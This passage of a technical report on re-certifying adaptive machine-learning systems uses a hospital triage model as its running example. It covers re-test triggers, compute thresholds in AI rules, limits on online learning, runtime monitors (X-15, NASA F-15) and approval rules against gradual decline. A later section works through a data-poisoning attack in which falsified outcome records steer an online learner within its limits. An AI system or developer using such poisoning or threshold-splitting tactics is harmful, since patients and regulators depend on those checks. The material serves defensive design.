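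With an online learner, a population trigger can also fail to fire when re-verification is needed. Suppose the model adapts to an unusual winter in which most patients have influenza. In spring the mix of patients returns to what it was at certification, so a trigger that compares current patients with the certified population doesn't fire. But the model may now perform worse on ordinary patients than it did at certification. The hospital therefore also has to compare current patients with those in the model's recent training data.

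### Elapsed time

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to enforce, because nobody has to judge whether anything has changed. It also limits how long an unnoticed problem can last. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs a certificate for the system it uses to manage software updates. According to a presentation by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the certificate lasts at most three years and can be extended for another three. It covers the manufacturer's procedures, so renewing it doesn't mean anyone has retested the cars.

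A fixed test date is unrelated to risk. An annual test wastes money if the model and its patients are stable, and it can come far too late after a sudden change. Scheduled tests therefore work best as a backstop to other triggers.

An online learner has to stop learning during a scheduled test, because otherwise the results would come from many different versions. The triage test takes about 170 days, so the hospital would have to stop the learning for nearly half of each year and would lose much of the benefit of an online learner.

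### Further training and general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models can't easily list every use a change might affect, so some rules are based on how much further training a model has received. The usual measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes.

European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative compute threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. By this test, a company takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 1 × 10²⁵. A modification that used 0.9 × 10²⁵ would fall below it, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

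Anthropic once used a similar rule for its own models. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts computing operations and adjusts for better training methods. It also required tests every three months to detect gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). In 2024 the company lengthened this interval to six months. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and moved to risk reports every three to six months.

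Compute is easy to count in advance, but it is a poor guide to how much a change will affect a system. Adding the line to Claude Code's system prompt that made its programming worse used no training compute. Continuous learning can also stay below a compute threshold for years. A model that used a ten-thousandth of its original training compute each day would take more than nine years to use a third of that original amount.

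Other rules for these models depend more on judgement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for a new assessment if a significant change in how the company deploys a model means its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Carmakers have to answer a similar question about their old test results. The rule can cover a new tool or feature that involves no training, but the company decides when it applies.

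The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines several kinds of trigger. Developers of the riskiest models run lighter tests at points they define themselves, for instance by time, training compute or access to new tools. They update their report on a model if they have reason to think their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold. They also send an update for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

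California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. The largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and must review those frameworks every year. Outsiders can compare a developer's decisions with its stated criteria, but a developer that sets a high bar for "substantial" will seldom have to report a modification.

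### Splitting one change into several

Any threshold gives developers a reason to split a large change into parts that each stay below it. This can also happen without anyone meaning to evade the rule, since many teams prefer to release small changes.

The European Commission regulation forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones, but doesn't explain how to recognise a split. Under the EBA draft, a bank must count changes of the same nature together. For example, if it introduces a new method of estimating recoveries for some types of collateral and later extends the method to others, it has made one change. It must also count together different changes that it makes at the same time.

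The draft allows an exception if the change takes more than a year to introduce and splitting it into phases makes the work more efficient. The bank then notifies its supervisor of its plan for the phases and can measure each one separately. Three phases that each reduced risk-weighted exposures by 6% would together reduce them by about 17%, above the 15% threshold, but no single phase would be large enough to need permission. This is a large concession, though the supervisor does see the plan.

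A bank could also make several different changes one after another. Each change is compared only with the model as it was just before that change. Four unrelated changes, each reducing exposures by 4.9%, would therefore reduce them by about 18% in total (0.951⁴ = 0.818). The draft doesn't expressly group changes like these, so the bank might only have to report each one after making it. Supervisors could still intervene, but they would have to work out the combined effect themselves.

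The remedy is to measure cumulative change from the certified version. SB 53 does this for compute in its definition of a frontier model, which adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to that used for the original training. For most products, cumulative change in behaviour is a better measure. The hospital could keep the records of 2,000 past patients and run them through both the certified model and the current one. If each of five successive updates changed the flags of a different 20 patients, the total would reach 60, or 3%, at the third update. A 3% trigger would fire then, although each update had changed only 1%.

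If a later update reversed an earlier one, the total would fall again, which is reasonable because the model would be back to behaving like the version the regulator tested. The comparison needs no outcome data, so the hospital can repeat it every night. It is the most useful trigger for an online learner because it turns thousands of tiny steps into one event that somebody has to respond to.

The method has two weaknesses. A model might keep its old answers for the 2,000 stored patients while changing its answers for a new kind of patient, so the hospital should regularly add recent patients to the set. The count of changed flags also includes improvements as well as errors, so it can show only that a test is due.

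A change can also be split between organisations. The vendor adjusts the model, the managers raise the cut-off and the laboratory changes a unit, and each regards its own change as minor. Someone at the hospital should therefore keep a single running total of changes for the whole system and reset it only after a full re-test. If a partial re-test also reset it, a developer could make a long series of changes without ever repeating the whole test. Even after a full re-test, the change plan's comparison with the original version still applies.

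### Triggers for the triage model

A partial re-test is enough if only the system has changed and nobody has retrained the model. The developer runs the altered system on all the patients from the current version's test, including the 400 true cases. This takes days because the patients' outcomes are already known. The hospital needs a full re-test, with 400 new true cases, if the patients have changed or nobody knows the cause of a problem. A retrained model also needs a full re-test, because the change plan allows each test set to be used for only one release decision.

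| Trigger | Measurement | Threshold | Responsible person | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the system | Changes to any component listed as fixed | Any change | Developer's head of testing | Partial before use, but full if the model is retrained or replaced |
| Cumulative change | Flags that differ from the certified version's, among 2,000 stored patients | 3%, then 6% | Developer's head of testing | Partial at 3%, full at 6% |
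| Fall in performance | True cases flagged in the last 13 weeks | Fewer than 226 of 260 | Named doctor | Full |
| Change of use | Plans to use the model on other patients or in another department | Any plan | Hospital's medical director | Full, before the new use begins |
| Change of population | Share of true cases over 75 in the last 13 weeks | More than 50% | Named doctor | Partial by age group at once, then full |
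| Elapsed time | Time since the last full re-test | 12 months | Hospital's medical director | Full |
| Further training | New training cases since the last full re-test | 10% of the original training set | Developer's head of testing | Partial |

The thresholds of 3%, 6% and 10% are starting points, which the developer should adjust after seeing how much the flags usually change after a harmless update. The threshold for further training matters only if the model learns in service, because a planned update gets a full test before release. That test also restarts the 12-month clock, so the time trigger fires only if the developer goes a year without releasing a new version.

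Because a full re-test takes so long, the hospital also has to decide in advance what to do while it waits. If the model's performance falls, the named doctor could lower the cut-off within its tested range. Staff would have more false alarms to check, but the model would miss fewer patients while the hospital looked for the cause.

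## Limiting how fast and how far a system may learn

A developer who chooses bounded online learning must decide at certification how much the model may change before anyone has new evidence about it. The four limits cover the size of each learning step, how far the parameters may move in total from their certified values, which parts of the model may change, and what the model may output.

### Step size and total distance

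A learning rate doesn't limit the size of a step. In the earlier example, one parameter of the triage model moved by 0.007, but it would have moved ten times as far if the patient's input had been 10 instead of 1. To limit the step, the software calculates the length of each proposed step (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters) and shrinks any step that is too long.

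Suppose the triage model is linear. It multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the results to get the log-odds of deterioration, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. A risk of 0.50 has log-odds of 0. If every patient's inputs have a length of at most 10, and every step has a length of at most 0.001, then:

change in log-odds per update ≤ 10 × 0.001 = 0.01

One update can raise a predicted risk from 0.50 to at most 0.5025. But 1,000 updates in the same direction can raise the log-odds by 10, and the risk to 0.99995. The department sees 1,020 patients a week, so a model that updates after every outcome could change this much in a week without breaking its step limit.

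Updates rarely all point in the same direction. If their directions were random, 1,000 steps would typically move the parameters only about 0.03 from their starting values. A steady bias in the data is more dangerous because it pushes most steps the same way.

A distance limit caps the total. After each update, the software measures how far the parameters are from the certified ones. If the distance is more than 0.05, it moves them back to the nearest point inside the limit. However many updates there are:

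total change in log-odds ≤ 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

A risk of 0.50 can then rise to 0.62 at most, or fall to 0.38.

The developer can check before release whether this cap is tight enough to keep the certificate valid. Suppose the model flags patients whose predicted risk is above 0.40. A shift of 0.5 can remove a flag only if the certified model scored the patient between 0.40 and 0.52. If 328 of the 400 true cases in the certification test scored above 0.52, every model within the cap will flag at least those 328. The cap therefore guarantees a sensitivity of only 0.82 on that test, which is below the regulator's minimum, so it is too loose to rely on by itself.

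With a limit of 0.01, only scores between 0.40 and 0.42 would be in doubt. If 354 true cases scored above 0.42, the worst model inside the limit would still reach the pass mark in the change plan. The original test would then cover the sensitivity of every version the limit allows, as long as the patients stayed the same. But the model could hardly learn anything, since a risk of 0.50 could rise only to 0.525. A model that needs to change more will stay at its limit, so the hospital should re-verify the model when it reaches the limit.

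### A speed limit based on detection time

If the hospital keeps the looser limit of 0.05, it has to notice a decline in service before the decline has gone far. The number of true cases it needs to detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁ is roughly:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.645 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, n is about 250, which the hospital reaches in about 118 days, including the label delay.

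A model that updates daily changes about 120 times in that period, so the sample doesn't describe any single version. The test also becomes weaker. If sensitivity falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.85 while the hospital collects the cases, the chance of detecting the decline drops from 80% to about 40%.

The hospital can at least stop the model from reaching its distance limit before the test is complete:

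largest daily step = distance limit / detection time = 0.05 / 118 ≈ 0.0004

With daily steps of 0.001, the model could reach the limit in 50 days, by which time the hospital would know the outcomes of fewer than 60 true cases.

Five similar hospitals running the same model could learn faster by sharing data. Together they would see 250 true cases in 18 days. With the 30-day label delay, detection would take 48 days, which allows daily steps of about 0.001. More data would not shorten the label delay, so the daily step could never safely exceed about 0.0017.

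A model that learns slowly still needs a limit on how far it may change, because small declines are much harder to detect than large ones. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.875 takes about 950 true cases, or roughly a year's worth at one hospital. A model that learns slowly enough could therefore get steadily worse without ever failing a quarterly check.

### Why deep networks are harder to bound

In a linear model, each parameter affects the output once and by a known amount, but in a deep network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so changes multiply. If each layer in a chain normally multiplies its input by 1, and each multiplier can vary by 5%, then one layer can raise the output by 5%, ten layers can raise it by 63%, and fifty layers can make it more than 11 times as large.

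The usual methods of calculating a bound overestimate how much a network's output can vary. Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take, and passes these ranges from layer to layer. Suppose one unit's value lies between 0.95 and 1.05, and a later layer subtracts two copies of that value from each other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1. Over many layers, such errors can grow until the calculated range includes almost any output, and the developer has to set a much tighter limit on learning than the network needs.

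Even a little fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour well outside the subject of the training data, so developers can't assume that small changes to parameters are harmless.

### Provably safe update regions

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) derives the limit on parameter changes from the performance requirement. The method searches for a box around the certified parameters, with an allowed range for each parameter, such that every model inside the box meets the requirement. An optimiser enlarges the box as much as it can, but is penalised if the interval bounds show that some model inside might fail. A final calculation checks the resulting box.

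The developer can then train the model on any data with any method. If a training step takes a parameter outside its range, the software resets it to the nearest limit. The proof covers every model whose parameters are within their ranges, so it doesn't depend on what the new data contain.

The proof does depend on the test data, so the method adds a safety margin for chance. For a measure between 0 and 1, N test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2N). With the triage model's 400 true cases, this comes to 6.1 points. Guaranteeing a sensitivity of 0.85 would therefore require every model in the box to flag at least 91.1% of these cases, but the certified model itself flags only 90%. The developer would need about 1,660 true cases to reduce the margin to 3 points. An exact binomial calculation gives a smaller margin, but the hospital would still need many more cases than it has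 for a box of useful size.

The published results are encouraging for small networks. On a test in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time, the method performed about as well as methods with no guarantee, while guaranteeing a minimum accuracy on the earlier digits. For a larger image network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the final layer after the first task. For language models, they trained a linear classifier on the models' fixed representations of text. They acknowledge that their bounds loosen with depth, which can leave the early layers of a deep network effectively frozen.

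They also found that the largest box is not always the most useful. In one experiment with digits, the standard box allowed an accuracy of only 20% on a new task. When the team used a sample of the new task's data to decide which 82.5% of the parameters to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%. A developer who expects a particular kind of drift, such as an ageing population, could use the same method to choose which parameters stay free.

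*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. An engineer lists the actions that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The method then finds a range for each parameter within which the system's preferred action is safe in every state where an unsafe action is possible, and keeps later training within those ranges.

A common alternative, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to parameters that mattered to the original task. The penalty sets no fixed limit on these changes, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. In the experiments, systems trained with penalties of this kind lost safe behaviour they had learned earlier, while systems confined to the box kept it.

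But the experiments used small grid worlds where an engineer can list every hazard, such as the holes in a frozen lake. Nobody can list every patient who would be harmed if they weren't flagged. The guarantee also covers only the original task, so it wouldn't help with a danger that appeared after certification.

### Letting only a few parameters change

For now, these methods work best if most of the network is frozen. If only the last layer can change, the model is linear in the features that the frozen layers compute. The simple arithmetic for steps and distances then applies again, provided the features have a maximum length.

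Logistic recalibration goes further. It freezes the whole model and adjusts only two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order of risk, so discrimination doesn't change, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out. This kind of update suits models like the kidney-injury ones that Davis, Lasko and colleagues tested, which overestimated risk but still ranked patients well. It can't repair a model that has started to rank patients wrongly.

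*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* argues that an adjustment that changes how patients rank by risk produces a different risk model and should not count as recalibration. A regulator could write this distinction into a certificate, allowing recalibration in service but requiring a full test for any change to that ranking.

The two numbers still need limits. Setting a to −0.5 and leaving b at 1 has the same effect on the triage model's flags as raising the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.52. In the earlier example, that would lower sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.82.

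Such a small adjustment can make a model much better calibrated. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that predicted whether Covid-19 inpatients would survive for 28 days. The system checked calibration on a window of 2,000 patients, which it moved forward 500 patients at a time. It updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risks exceeded 0.03. All the updating methods gave similar discrimination and much better calibration than the original model. The team chose logistic recalibration because it needed fewer patients and had fewer parameters to tune. They found that changing only *a* worked almost as well as changing both numbers.

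### Online recalibration with a performance guarantee

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2022), by Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, presents a way to keep adjusting a clinical model while guaranteeing that, on average, the adjusted model's predictions will be at most slightly worse than those of the original left unchanged. The method keeps a probability distribution over the possible adjustments and updates it as outcomes arrive. A second version allows for the right adjustment to change over time.

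A simplified learner shows how such a guarantee is possible. It combines the predictions of the certified model and one recalibrated model, giving each a weight of one half at the start. After each outcome, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the model that predicted it better. The loss for each patient is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the learner gave to what actually happened. Then:

learner's total loss ≤ certified model's total loss + ln 2

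The learner starts with half its weight on the certified model, so it assigns the whole series of outcomes at least half the probability that the certified model does. Its total log loss can therefore exceed the certified model's by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Over 1,000 patients, that is at most 0.0007 extra per patient on average, whatever the outcomes are.

This guarantee is stronger than any a step limit can provide, because it concerns prediction quality. But it covers only the average loss, so sensitivity could still fall at a particular cut-off or in a small group of patients. The simple proof also assumes that each outcome is known before the next prediction, but the triage model makes more than 4,000 predictions during its label delay. Finally, the learner is judged against recorded outcomes, which may be wrong.

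*Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) proves that, with enough predictions, an algorithm can reduce one measure of calibration error to ε while adding at most ε² to the average loss. For an error of 0.1, the extra loss would be at most 0.01. The algorithm draws each prediction at random from a distribution it calculates, so two identical patients might get different risk estimates. A hospital would have to decide whether it could accept that.

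### Limiting outputs

A limit on outputs works for any type of model. The hospital could run the certified model alongside the learner and keep the learner's log-odds within 0.5 of the certified model's. This gives a deep network the same cap that the distance limit of 0.05 gave the linear model, and the developer doesn't have to prove anything about the network's parameters.

A one-way limit protects patients better. The learner may add flags but can't remove any that the certified model raises, so it can never miss a patient whom the certified model would have caught. If it learns something wrong, the harm is extra false alarms, which staff can notice the same day. But the learner also can't reduce false alarms, which may be what the hospital wanted it to do.

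Anisimov and colleagues warn that overriding unsafe actions while a system runs may hide that the system has lost its ability to act safely. The hospital should so record how often its limit changes an output. If the limit used to change the output for one patient in 1,000 and now changes it for one in 20, the learner has changed a great deal, even if the final outputs still look normal.

### Runtime assurance and the X-15 accident

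Runtime assurance extends output limits to whole control systems. A learned controller, which nobody can fully verify, normally operates the machine while a monitor checks that the machine stays within safe limits. If the machine is about to leave those limits, a simpler, verified controller takes over. The safety case depends on the monitor and the simpler controller, so the learned controller can change without invalidating it.

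A fatal X-15 accident in 1967 shows the danger of relying on a person to make the switch. The X-15 was an American rocket plane, and one of the three built had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) explains that the MH-96 kept increasing its gain (how strongly it moved the controls in response to an error) until it detected signs of instability, then reduced it. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

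*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, electrical arcing in an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's power supply, and instrument warning lights came on. The aircraft slowly turned off its heading. Almost four minutes after launch, the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, killing Adams.

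The electrical fault started the accident, and Barshi and colleagues also blame ground controllers for continuing the flight despite clear signs of trouble. But they attribute the break-up to the oscillation. They conclude that Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. The evidence suggests he forgot while his workload was extremely high. The MH-96's tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain was already known.

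In 2008, Dydek and colleagues attributed more of the accident to the controller. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and found that the MH-96 could not compensate. But their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas the real one did. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), Orr, Statler and Barshi used reconstructed flight data and pointed to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures. Their explanation seems better supported.

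*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the X-15 crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. NASA still drew on the X-15's design for adaptive control of the Space Launch System, a large rocket, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

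### NASA's F-15 trials

In 2006, NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 with three small neural networks (for pitch, roll and yaw) that learned during flight. Conventional software still controlled the aircraft, and the networks learned corrections to add to its commands, updating 80 times a second. The design included all four kinds of limit. A gain set the speed of learning, the networks' weights had maximum values, learning could change only these three networks, and monitors could return the aircraft to conventional control.

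The team needed more than one attempt to design the monitors. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a first version that disengaged the network if the aircraft exceeded a limit, such as one on acceleration. When the team simulated a fault in which the network suddenly commanded a large, sustained pitch-up, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll fault, the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit.

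The team solved this with a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. Commands can change quickly within a moving window. If they keep going in one direction, they reach its edge, and the limiter slows them and signals the network to stop learning. If this lasts for more than a fraction of a second, the conventional controller takes over. In the same pitch fault, the peak was about 2.3 g. The limiter was sometimes too sensitive, and in a few simulations it disengaged the network almost immediately.

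Label delay has a similar effect to the aircraft's momentum, because the triage model can keep getting worse until the outcomes arrive. A hospital should therefore also monitor something it can measure immediately, such as the number of flags each day. The certified triage model is an obvious backup, but it protects current patients only if it still works well on them.

The flight tests showed no consistent overall improvement from learning. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) reports tests in which the software held one tail surface still to imitate a failure while two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. With the network learning, the pitch response generally improved, and in one case the unwanted roll fell by 30%. But in two of three tests, one pilot experienced a rolling oscillation and rated sideways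 control at 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

The limits on learning were partly responsible. To stop the network from reacting to every small error, engineers had given it a dead zone, a range of errors that did not trigger learning. The roll errors during the oscillation fell inside this range, so the network never adjusted the weight that could have corrected the problem. Another weight reached its maximum, which may have limited the improvement in pitch. Tighter limits are therefore not always safer, and developers should test a learning system with its limits in place. NASA later flew a redesigned controller that performed significantly better.

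The pilots were learning too. One pilot's rating for precise flying with the failed tail surface improved from 5 on the first attempt to 3 on a later date, both without the network. If the second flight had used the network, the improvement might have been credited to it. Hospitals face the same difficulty when staff get used to a new model.

### Poisoned data within the limits

A learner can stay within all its limits and still learn what an attacker wants. Data poisoning means feeding a system false or misleading examples so that it learns the wrong thing. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who watch an online learner and choose each bad example based on what it has learned so far. The attackers can use only examples from a permitted range, for instance because the system rejects outliers.

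One of their test problems is a learner that estimates an average:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × new value

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose the true average is 0, and an attacker replaces 5% of the values with 10, the highest value permitted. The estimate will settle around 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A lower learning rate makes the estimate take longer to settle but doesn't change the value it settles around.

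One defence is to pull the estimate towards a fixed value, such as 0. But a pull towards 0 that is strong enough to halve the attacker's effect would also make the learner estimate a true average of 2 as 1. Bose and colleagues calculate the worst damage any such attacker could do to an averaging learner and to linear classifiers, so that a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for protection.

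How often the attacker strikes also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that compares tasks with each other, where a task is a batch of training data. It proves that the learner still converges if poisoned tasks make up an ever smaller share of the total. That result doesn't cover an attacker who can poison 5% of the data indefinitely.

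Someone with access to the outcome records could attack the triage model by recording that dialysis patients stayed well when they had deteriorated. An honest mistake could do the same harm, for example if the kidney ward records deteriorations in a separate system. Suppose dialysis patients have such distinctive blood results that the model can lower their log-odds by the full 0.5 and hardly change anyone else's. With steps of 0.001, this takes at least 50 updates, each within the limits.

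Suppose 20 of the 400 true cases in the certification test were dialysis patients, and the certified model caught 18 of them. If ten of those 18 scored between 0.40 and 0.52, the poisoned model misses them, and sensitivity for dialysis patients falls from 0.90 to 0.40. Overall sensitivity falls only to 0.875. The hospital would need about a year to detect that drop, and might never detect it if it relied on the false records. The one-way output limit would prevent this attack, because the learner couldn't remove flags that the certified model raised. The attacker could still cause false alarms, but staff would see those at once.

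## Testing a series of updates without approving a gradual decline

An error rate that is normal for a single trial can be too high for a long series of updates. Suppose a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing a test. If a developer submits a harmful version every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the developer submits one every week, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. These are worst cases, since few developers submit only harmful versions.

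A model can also decline without any test giving a wrong result. Suppose each new version of the triage model only has to come within 2 percentage points of its predecessor's sensitivity. Six versions that each lose 1 point all satisfy this rule, but together they lower sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.84, below the regulator's minimum. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where the same thing can happen if each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

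Outsiders are unlikely to notice a gradual decline. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on the governance of adaptive medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation because it isn't a reportable event.

### Choosing the version to compare with

Feng and colleagues wrote their 2019 paper to find out which approval rules prevent bio-creep. They call an update from f to f′ acceptable if f′ is no more than a fixed margin ε worse on every measure, and better on at least one:

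m(f′, P) ≥ m(f, P) − ε on every measure, and m(f′, P) > m(f, P) on at least one

Requiring each update to improve at least one measure doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the certified triage model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. A version with 0.88 and 0.86 would be an acceptable replacement. The developer could then submit a version with 0.89 and 0.84, which gains 1 point of sensitivity and loses 2 of specificity. Both updates are acceptable, but the model is now 1 point worse than the certified version on both measures.

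The paper simulates one manufacturer whose versions get worse in this way, with a margin of 5 points, and another whose versions first improve and then alternately worsen and improve. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Each candidate must be acceptable compared with | Versions steadily get worse | Versions improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original stays in use) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
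| The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, a manufacturer that compared each candidate only with the latest version lost 7 points of sensitivity over about nine approved updates. Comparing only with the original prevented this. But in the second simulation, it let the manufacturer give up much of what the model had gained, because a version far worse than the current one could still beat the original. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations. The triage model's change plan, which follows the FDA in comparing candidates with both the original and the current version, should avoid most of these losses.

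### Spending and regaining an error budget

A harmful version can still pass by luck, even when it is compared with the right versions. Feng and colleagues address this by limiting the bad approval count, the expected number of bad approvals in the last W rounds of testing. An approval is bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any version approved before it.

The manufacturer starts with an error budget, such as 0.2. Each test uses up an amount equal to its chance of passing a bad version, and the manufacturer gets this amount back when the test is more than W rounds old. If a new version arrives every round and W is 15, each test can have about a 1.3% chance (0.2/15) of passing a bad version.

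Comparing a candidate with many earlier versions uses no more of the budget than comparing it with one. The manufacturer starts with the oldest version and continues to the next only if the candidate passes. A bad candidate can get through only by passing the first comparison it should fail, so the chance of an error is the same as in a single test.

Without the window, the budget would have to cover every future round, and the tests would eventually become too strict for almost any update to pass. But the window still lets errors accumulate slowly. A budget of 0.2 for every 15 rounds allows about two bad approvals in 150 rounds.

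A more generous policy in the same paper lets the manufacturer earn extra budget by proving that a version is better than the previous best. Ordinary approvals don't earn any, because otherwise a manufacturer could build up budget by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

Stricter tests delay good updates as well as bad ones. In one simulation, the manufacturer retrained a weak model on a growing dataset. The policy with an error budget ended at a sensitivity of 0.952, almost as high as the 0.958 from approving every update. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 with the error budget, compared with 0.922 when every update was approved. The delay would matter less for the triage model, which starts at 0.90 and has less to gain from each update.

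Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. *AEGIS* reports that medical AI products on the market are generally locked after authorisation, so there is still little experience to check the simulations against.

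### When the population changes

These guarantees assume that the population stays roughly constant, but a change that affects every version equally does little harm. If new patients lower every version's sensitivity by 5 points, the better version still ranks higher, and in the simulations the error rate hardly changed.

The policies fail when the ranking of the versions keeps changing. For example, a version trained during an influenza winter might beat the certified model in February and do worse in June. In a simulation with changing rankings, the policy with an error budget ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model without updates. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using their policies.

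Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, presents a method for changing populations that learns which approval rule to follow. It starts with several rules, ranging from approving every update at once to never using the model. When a batch of outcomes arrives, the method calculates the average loss that each rule's choice of model would have caused, and adjusts the rule's weight:

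new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

At λ = 1.6, about the rate in the simulations, the weight of a rule with a loss of 0.08 grows about 3% per round relative to that of a rule with a loss of 0.10. After 40 rounds, the first rule has 3.6 times as much weight as the second.

The system can also abstain and leave the decision to staff, which counts as a fixed loss. This option makes it possible to guarantee that the average loss stays below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin, provided that the population never changes by more than a stated amount from one period to the next.

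Feng tried the method on the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients in Boston. Over ten years, the loss of an unchanged model for predicting hospital deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the learning method kept its average loss at around 0.08. Approving every retrained version without a test did slightly better, at 0.075, so the data contained few bad updates for the method to stop. Random shifts in the records' dates, added to protect patients' privacy, probably hid some of the drift.

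A regulator shouldn't rely on this guarantee alone. It requires somebody to state the largest possible change in advance, and a software update like the one to the mammography equipment could exceed any reasonable figure overnight. Like the guarantee for online recalibration, it covers only the average loss. But the option to abstain is worth copying. Emergency departments triaged patients before the model existed, and they could do so again for a few weeks if nobody trusted the current version.

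### Why a test set wears out

New test cases are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse old ones. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by reuse from those that would happen anyway.

Suppose the triage model's developer makes 20 versions that are exactly as good as the certified one and tests them on the same 400 true cases. Each measured sensitivity has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.928 by luck, nearly 3 points too high. This would happen even with a fresh test set. Statisticians have standard corrections for it, as they do for the number of tests.

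Reusing the test set adds a problem that these corrections don't solve. Once the developer has seen some results, the next version depends on the test cases. A developer who knew the test set could write a program that flags exactly those 400 patients and nobody else, which would get a perfect score but miss every future case. Hardly anyone would do this deliberately, but a developer who keeps every change that raises the score is doing something similar on a smaller scale.

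The safest remedy is to use fresh cases for each decision, as the triage model's plan does. An assessor who has to reuse a sealed set should report as little as possible, because each reported score reveals a little about which changes suit those particular patients.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, take this to its limit by having the assessor report only whether each version passed. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. With one yes-or-no answer per test, the developer's possible choices form a tree, with one possible first version, two second versions (one for each answer), four third versions, and so on. Ten tests involve at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible versions. The test cases can influence which of these the developer submits only through the answers. If the assessor controls the error rate over the whole tree,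 the result holds whichever path the developer takes.

The simplest way to do this is to divide the error rate equally among the versions. A total of 5% then gives each version about 0.005%, which is so strict that few good updates would pass. In the paper's method, when a version passes, its share instead goes to the tests that follow. A developer who is sure that every version will pass can put the whole 5% on the first test and carry it forward after each success, although one failure would leave nothing for later tests. The assessor can also relax the tests somewhat if successive versions make similar errors. In the paper's experiments, these methods controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good updates than equal division did.

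REUSE, the method in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, also returns only decisions, but it has no fixed number of tests. With one candidate per round, the error rate allowed in round t, after p approvals, is:

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

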